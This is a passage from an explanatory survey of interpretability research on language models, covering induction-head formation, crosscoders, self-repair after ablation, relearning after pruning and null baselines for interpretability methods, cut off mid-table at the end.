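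Induction heads formed in the same period, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve. The change did not coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings, and it also occurred when the researchers trained some small models on different data.

The models' errors provide more specific evidence. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Afterwards, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Unlike a general improvement in prediction, an induction circuit would explain that mistake.

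Olsson and colleagues caution that induction heads and better in-context learning could have a common cause. For instance, the models might have learned at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. They also had only 15 snapshots for the large models, so the shared timing is weaker evidence that one caused the other.

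They therefore tested the link with the altered architecture that gave one-layer models in-context learning, in which each head can also draw on the preceding token. An attention head decides how much to attend to position j by comparing the current token with a list of numbers called the key, k_j. In the altered models, each head used a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

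During training, the model learned a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. Altering the keys in this way made in-context learning develop sooner in deeper models. The one-layer result is evidence against the idea that in-context learning has to wait until a model can combine layers, although the altered keys could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token.

Ablation provides the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small attention-only models, in-context learning began to depend on the induction heads when the abrupt change started, and it still depended on them at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models.

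Muşat and colleagues let training change only the three directions that make up an induction head in their simplified transformer. The head still formed, slightly sooner than usual, and the loss fell in much the same way, so nothing else in the network could have caused the improvement. However, the training data were artificial.

A part's role can also change as the circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to label an item using two labelled examples in its context. The transformer first learned to pick one of those two labels at random, then suddenly became almost perfect as induction heads formed in its second layer. In the finished network, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, those heads directly helped reduce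 the loss, a role that the finished network does not reveal.

### Four snapshots of a small language model

These studies followed a known circuit. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) instead looked for large changes of any kind. They used the small two-layer model in which researchers had already identified the induction circuit using susceptibilities. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head.

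They computed these lists for 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints, which mark the ends of stages that earlier researchers had identified from changes in the local learning coefficient. They plotted the lists with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible, and coloured each point by the kind of token, such as the start of a word, the end of a word or a space. The points formed a long, thin, striped shape that they call the "rainbow serpent".

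| Training step | What the model had been learning | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Common pairs of tokens | A thin shape with the kinds of token mixed together |
| 9,000 | Longer patterns, then heads that attend to the previous token | A group of spacing tokens separate from the rest |
| 17,500 | Induction heads | A thicker shape, with repeated patterns along one side |
| 49,900 | No main change identified | Clear stripes, and a "fin" of spacing tokens |

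The shape is thin because most tokens differ mainly in their average susceptibility across all the heads, which accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved away from word endings. The second principal component's share of the variation among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening is not an artifact of the plot. Other measurements also show that the induction heads developed mostly in this period.

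The spacing tokens (spaces, new lines, tabs and similar characters) behaved unexpectedly. The ones that formed the fin mostly came after other spacing tokens, and those further out along it had more spacing tokens before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to distinguish and count spacing tokens, perhaps spread across many heads, but they don't yet know how it would work. The susceptibilities might instead reflect how predictable the tokens are, since a long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict.

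Four copies of the model, each trained from a different seed, ended with a similar overall layout and a spacing fin, although different heads handled repeated patterns in each. During training, the spacing tokens separated from the main shape in the first two copies but not in the other two. Similar finished networks can therefore have different histories, and a stage seen in one run may not be necessary.

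Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP distorts large distances and makes the density of points look more even than it is. To guard against false patterns, they varied the number of neighbours UMAP uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. Even so, the fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components. It seems to be separated by information in the fourth and later components, each accounting for at most 0.33% of the variation. Gordon and colleagues, in their later study of Pythia-14M, used UMAP only for illustration and found their clusters by other means.

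The tokenizer may also have made the fin prominent. It has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often treats a space as a separate token, so spacing tokens are very common, especially in code. A model with a different tokenizer might not develop the same structure.

### Following features with crosscoders

The points in these plots are tokens, so the plots don't show which features the network represents. A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder on every checkpoint, but each would produce its own dictionary, with no reliable way to match their entries. A crosscoder avoids this by describing several checkpoints with one shared list of feature strengths. If h_t is the list of activations at checkpoint t, a simple version is

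f = ReLU(Σ E_t h_t + b), ĥ_t = D_t f + c_t

and its loss is

Σ ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖D_t,i‖

The sums run over checkpoints, and the last term also sums over features. Each checkpoint t has its own dictionary D_t, and column i of it, D_t,i, gives the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. The column's length shows how strongly the feature is present. If a feature does not help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its length there towards zero. Lengths of 0, 0.1, 1 and 0.4 at four successive checkpoints would describe a feature that appears, peaks and then weakens.

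Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They divide training into two phases:

- In the statistical learning phase, the models mainly learn how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. The loss falls quickly to about the lowest level that this knowledge alone allows.
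- In the feature learning phase, which begins around step 1,000, most of the lasting features start to form. More complex features tend to appear later, though the correlation is modest (0.31).

Some features were present in the random initial weights and mostly faded during training. Around step 1,000, many features turned almost at right angles to their previous directions, and after that they turned more slowly.

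Because a crosscoder uses the same list f at every checkpoint, each feature has the same strength on a given input throughout training, apart from the change in length. A neuron like the one Cammarata followed, which responded first to "iy" and eventually to "do it yourself", might therefore appear as one feature fading and another emerging. Some apparent births and deaths could be gradual changes in what a feature responds to.

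In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is expected if induction features depend on previous-token features. The timing is harder to reconcile with the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens reported by Olsson and colleagues, because at about 2 million tokens per step, these induction features appeared after 20 billion tokens or more. Differences between the models may explain the gap. So may the fact that Ge and colleagues examined a single middle layer, where a feature could appear long after the first induction heads had formed.

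Crosscoders can also show that different features support the same ability at different times during training. Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's performance.

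Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such changes in three models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much removing a feature would harm the choice of the correct verb form at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the feature's total over all the checkpoints. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
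|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Bayazit and colleagues interpret the pattern as progress from particular word fragments to more general grammatical categories. The shares show when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered compared with other features. Comparing only two checkpoints can mislead. In the last row, someone who looked at only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that the "man" feature had kept its role throughout, when it had almost no effect in between.

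### In-context learning that disappears

A network can also lose a whole strategy during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports experiments in which a transformer could label an item either by using a labelled example in its context or by recalling the label from its weights. The context always contained the example it needed, so in-context learning was enough to solve the task. The network learned to use the context, but with much longer training it gradually switched to recalling labels from its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that an ability was disappearing. Earlier researchers had stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak, and could easily have taken it to be permanent.

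Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning is a hybrid. The network recalls labels from its weights but still uses the context to narrow down the choice. The two strategies compete but share parts of their circuits. In this setting, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time. Examining the finished network could reveal how the hybrid works, but not that some of its parts had once supported in-context learning.

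Singh and colleagues also used their explanation to find a training setup in which in-context learning persists, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the original runs. Olsson and colleagues saw no similar decline in their language models, whose in-context learning score stayed at about 0.4 until training ended. But they point out that a model could replace one way of using the context with another without changing its score.

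## What does it show when a network compensates for a damaged part?

Ablation is supposed to reveal what a part does, but the rest of the network may make up for its loss. Researchers use the word "repair" for three different processes:

- Other components compensate for an ablated one within a single run, while every weight stays fixed. This is self-repair in the usual sense.
- Further training changes the remaining weights until a lost ability returns.
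- A system that grows a pattern step by step regrows a piece that someone has erased.

They need separate explanations. A network with fixed weights, for instance, cannot learn to replace what it has lost.

### Direct and total effect

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It calculates the scores from the final running total, so a researcher can work out the direct effect of each head or block of neurons, meaning the amount it adds to a given token's score.

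A component can also influence the score through later components that use its output. Researchers measure the total effect, which includes these indirect routes, by ablating the component, letting all the later layers recompute, and recording how much the score changes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

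self-repair = change in the score − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judging the head by that drop alone would underestimate its direct contribution by more than half. The definition covers only direct contributions, so it is of little use for studying heads that mainly pass information to other heads.

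### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the margin, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

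When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads were now doing the copying. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers. Of the remaining four, two had given equal attention to both names and two had favoured "John".

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, because a network that loses random parts during training has to cope without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. They named the effect after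 the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

When a layer in the middle of the model was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause there, though it may contribute in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because a model in ordinary use never loses a layer. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a part, which would favour networks that can work without it, but they did not test this.

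### Repair without a replacement

Part of that 70% arose because the later blocks of neurons in Chinchilla, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call the normal behaviour erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, even though no other part has taken over the head's job.

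Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. For one head of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons that compensated most varied heavily with the text.

They also found a cause that involves no component at all. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by a number S that is proportional to the total's overall size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the total, so removing it makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

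change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, although every other component has the same output as before. The score fell by less than the direct effect even when the ablated head was in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no other component could respond to the ablation.

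Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but this figure is rough, and they describe it in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. Self-repair was also very erratic, and the loss of the same head could go almost unrepaired on one token and be more than made up for on another.

Their broader, more speculative explanation is that many layers each refine the prediction. If an early head fails to copy "Mary", the signal that a name is needed remains in the running total, and a later head that can copy names responds to it. In support of this, the backup heads sometimes copy names in other kinds of text when nothing has been ablated, and they begin to copy names when researchers feed them the running total that the name movers normally receive. "Backup" may therefore describe only what these heads do in one kind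 of sentence. However, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, which counts against the explanation, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that the parts that seem to react to an ablation were already opposing the ablated part. They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

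Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activation by degrees. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation it would have for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the right answer, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

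E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later part is a counterweight. With own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, it contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 at λ = 0. A researcher who compared only those two states might conclude that damage had switched the part on, even though the part followed the same rule throughout. A real reserve's contribution would stay flat until the core signal fell below some level, then rise.

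Of the 81 directions Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence against a switch, at least for these directions. But the team had selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, and they studied only one task in these four models. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule, all as counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in the true-or-false task, so its share probably varies considerably with the model, the task and the kind of intervention.

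### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several sources of repair together on the name task. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Components that now contributed more restored 0.51 of the lost margin, and normalisation restored 0.14. The other 0.32 came from suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the right name and now lowered it less.

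They then compared six Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. When the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin, the 410-million-parameter model made up about 0.55, so its margin ended slightly larger than before the ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model's margin still fell by about 0.38.

To find out how much the responses mattered, Gupta and colleagues repeated a similar ablation while holding the suppression heads and the main compensating heads at their normal outputs:

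| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The largest model still compensates, since it would have lost 1.02 without these responses. But it has less suppression to release, because its suppression heads normally subtract only 0.2 from the margin, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model.

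Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression exists for another reason. In the four smaller models, the margin rises above its final value in the middle layers, and later layers bring it back down. During training, the amount of suppression broadly tracked the size of this overshoot. The association doesn't prove causation, but self-repair could arise this way as a by-product of ordinary prediction. Compensation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has a stored plan for repair or that repair is one of its goals.

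### Removing parts together

Self-repair also means that a part may have a function even if ablating it has little effect. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either part P or part B works, while part N does nothing. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Ablation can distinguish B from N only once P is removed, because the network then needs B, but not N, to give the right answer.

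Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, the same influence on the output when slightly changed, and the same ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart.

Gong and colleagues' method first removes a known set of parts, then ranks the others by how much their ablation effects have grown. After removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads, it ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 67%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just how badly the model is damaged.

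In their version of the name task, ablating the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups were already active in the intact model, where their direct contribution was 0.57, and this rose to 1.68 when the name movers were ablated. Holding the backups at their normal outputs while the name movers were ablated reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

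Testing every combination is rarely possible. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for the name task, which has about 67 million possible subsets. They therefore sampled subsets, removed each one from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the margins. The margins were similar when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found subsets for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's margin. The circuit therefore left out parts of the model that matter once others are missing.

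### Relearning after pruning

If training continues after the damage, the remaining weights can change. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, deleted the top half, and resumed training. The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

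| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered after two passes of retraining, which is not especially fast, since the original training for this task took only three. The retraining also supplied labelled place names again, so the model could have relearned the concept from them without a hidden copy of what it had lost.

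In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons as a control did far more damage than deleting the place neurons, which complicates the claim that the place neurons were the most important ones. Recovery was slower at first after random deletion, but the model also had more lost performance to recover.

Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer had the largest share of highly ranked neurons before the deletion, and a layer two steps earlier had the largest share after retraining. However, the measure ranks neurons against each other, so some always rank highly. Deleting the top-ranked half could have changed which layer had the largest share even before any relearning.

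Before retraining, one neuron responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it also responded to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and, for a time, "Damascus". Neurons that took on the place concept tended to have represented something similar before, though the relationship was loose. This suggests that relearning uses what survives the damage, so deleting the neurons for an unwanted concept may not remove it permanently if training continues.

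### Patterns that regrow

Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues built a system in which regrowth is much closer to the biological kind. *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020) describes this system, a neural cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all follow the same learned rule and together form a picture, such as a lizard.

Each cell's state s is a list of 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one indicates whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can use them as signals between cells. At each step a cell has access to its own state and to how the states around it change in the horizontal and vertical directions, sₓ and sᵧ. It then updates its state:

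s ← s + m F(s, sₓ, sᵧ)

F is a small neural network with about 8,000 weights, and every cell uses the same ones. m is randomly 0 or 1, so about half the cells update at any step and no central clock coordinates them. Training starts from one living cell, runs the rule for a while, compares the grid with the target picture and adjusts the weights of F by gradient descent.

Three of the experiments that Mordvintsev and colleagues ran bear on regrowth:

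1. They trained the rule only to reach the picture after a certain number of steps. When they let it run for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some were almost stable.
2. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids and used the results of earlier runs as new starting points. The rule now had to maintain the picture as well as grow it. The aim was to make the picture an attractor, a state to which the system returns from nearby states.
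3. They also erased random circular areas from some of the grids before each training step, so the rule had to restore the picture from damage.

After the second experiment, the researchers cut away halves of finished patterns or a square from the middle. The lizard regrew well, rather as Trembley's hydras had, although training had included no deliberate damage. Other models trained with the same settings behaved differently. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that regrowth had also appeared spontaneously in Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies. But the regrowth was not entirely spontaneous, because early in training the pool contained many incomplete and misshapen patterns that the rule had to learn to correct.

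Models damaged during training regrew much more reliably than models trained without damage, even after rectangular cuts when training had used only circular ones. Mordvintsev and colleagues show this in animations but don't give success rates. Still, comparing models trained with and without damage tests where the ability to regrow comes from more directly than watching a finished system recover.

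This kind of damage also differs from ablating a head. Erasing half a lizard removes the states of some cells but leaves the rule intact, and the surviving cells can use it to rebuild the rest. An ablated head stays missing, however well other components compensate. Deleting some of the weights in F, which every cell shares, would be closer to ablating a head.

No cell needs a picture of the whole lizard to regrow it, but the 8,000 weights must still contain information about the target, since training adjusted them until the cells produced it. Mordvintsev and colleagues know there was a target because they chose it. Someone who saw only the regrowth could infer that the system returns to a particular state, but not that it had a target, since a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without having one.

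## How can real organisation be told from a pattern made by the method?

A clustering algorithm produces clusters from any data, and a sparse autoencoder produces features from any activations. These outputs are evidence of organisation only if they would probably have been different without it. To find out when this holds, researchers have tried their methods on networks with no organisation to find, on networks small enough to search completely, and on machines whose workings they already knew.

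### Patterns where there are none

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to depend on what the photographs showed. The analysis made many comparisons but didn't correct for matches that occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which a full analysis of a network known to lack the relevant mechanism still yields an explanation. The paper recommends comparing each finding with a null baseline, which is the result the same method gives on a system without the structure in question. The simplest such system is the same architecture with random weights. If a trained network gets a score T, and the researcher repeats the whole analysis on B random networks,

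p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T)/(B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes. A probe is a simple classifier or formula that researchers fit to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. The results show how much the choice of comparison matters:

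- In BERT, a language model, probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from randomised copies of BERT.
- Probes for parts of speech also beat guessing, but only the middle layers beat the randomised copies.
- In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, which fell to 38% after the signal passed through random layers. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

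The randomised copies in the third experiment kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. It can't show whether the model as a whole learned geography.

A weak null baseline may also leave out the most likely rival explanation. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) examines whether AI models trained on gene activity place genes close to the genes they regulate. Genes that are active together tend to be placed close together whether or not one regulates the other, so the strictest comparisons shuffled the regulation labels only among pairs of genes with similar joint activity. Many signals that had passed weaker controls disappeared in these comparisons.

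### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then judged, using only the explanation, whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

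| Measure | Trained and randomised networks compared |
|---|---|
| How well the explanation picks out the right words | Similar, especially in larger models |
| How accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations | Similar in many settings |
| How widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens | Wider in trained networks, and increasingly so in later layers |

The last measure is the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the feature's total activation across the examples that activate the feature most strongly. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In Pythia-6.9B before any training, one feature responded to "trainers", whether the text was about sports shoes or tennis coaches. A feature like this is easy to explain, but it only identifies a token.

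A feature that responds to many tokens has high entropy, but high entropy alone does not show that the organisation is real. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise, the features had high entropy but their explanations were useless. Only the trained network produced features with both high entropy and good explanations.

Text already has a sparse structure, because most words are rare, and random layers may largely preserve it. Heap and colleagues tentatively suggest this as one reason for the high scores. They conclude that the usual average scores can't show that autoencoders have found something learned, but not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

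Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. One baseline let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it could still learn something. Even so, high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

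### Several explanations that fit equally well

A finding can pass every comparison with random networks and still be only one of many that fit the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to test every candidate explanation.

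Their main example is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron in a way that matched its activations. There were about 536 valid assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

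They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the activations of one group with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

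The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But the two algorithms do have different intermediate steps, and this test could not distinguish between them.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. Language models do many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these examples suggest. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

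*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case in which a better experiment resolves the ambiguity. Parts A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Each candidate circuit ignores the parts outside it:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
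| Circuit with B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits fit the first two columns. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Setting each part to 1 when it would normally be 0 rules out every circuit except the one with both parts. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

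Some researchers think an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. That is reasonable for many practical purposes, but prediction and control are not enough to support a claim about how the network is organised, because rival explanations may place the same step in different parts of it.

Knowing the wiring in detail doesn't remove the problem either. *FlyHack* (2026) examines a model of fly vision whose connections follow those of a real fly's brain. The circuits that met the paper's criterion still varied with how the paper represented the model's parts and which trained copy it used.

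Interventions can still settle many specific claims about large networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports tests of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Interventions certified 220 of them, and for 89% the cost was within a range registered beforehand. But a claim that one circuit can do a job may be true even if another circuit in the same network can also do it.

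### Methods tried on a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The behaviours they studied were the start-up phases of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

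"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Of the remaining transistors, fewer than 400, some were necessary for only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation, but neither is specialised for a game. They carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting and the others did not.

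Other methods gave results that were misleading, partly right or right but uninformative:

| Method | Result | How the processor works |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The five shown in the paper are not directly related to brightness |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
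| Reduce the activity of all transistors to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock, and one follows the switch between reading and writing memory | Correct, but this says little about how the processor computes |

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Starting a game uses many operations at once, so damage to any of them looks like damage to the game. The same problem arises with a language model if the researcher studies a function as broad as answering questions.

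Jonas and Kording used the methods in fairly simple forms and on very little behaviour, and a processor differs from both a brain and a trained network. Their study shows that these methods can give misleading results on a system with clear, well-separated parts, but it can't show how often this happens with neural networks.

### Planted circuits and features

Researchers can also build neural networks whose internal organisation they know in advance. Tracr translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what every attention head and block of neurons does. These weights don't look much like those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore uses Tracr's transformers as templates for 85 others, which are trained so that their heads and blocks play the same roles as the template's. The benchmark also includes a transformer with a simplified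 version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2's name task. Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on these transformers and count how many of the planted parts it finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

Korznikov and colleagues planted features instead of circuits. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

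When all the features were equally common, three kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features' directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth kind, which always keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth kind recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features.

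An autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. The test that showed this was harsh, because it packed 32 features into each dimension and gave them no meaningful relationships. Nobody knows how closely real networks resemble this setup. A test with planted structure also shows only whether a method can find the kind of structure that someone thought to plant.

### What to put in place of a missing part

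Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its output with zero, with its average output, or with its output on another randomly chosen input (resampling). These choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a component's output h is 8 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half. Two later neurons compute |h − 10|, which the network adds to the score of the right answer. The component therefore contributes 2 to the score on every prompt.

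| Replacement for h | Score after ablation | Apparent role of the component |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 2 | |
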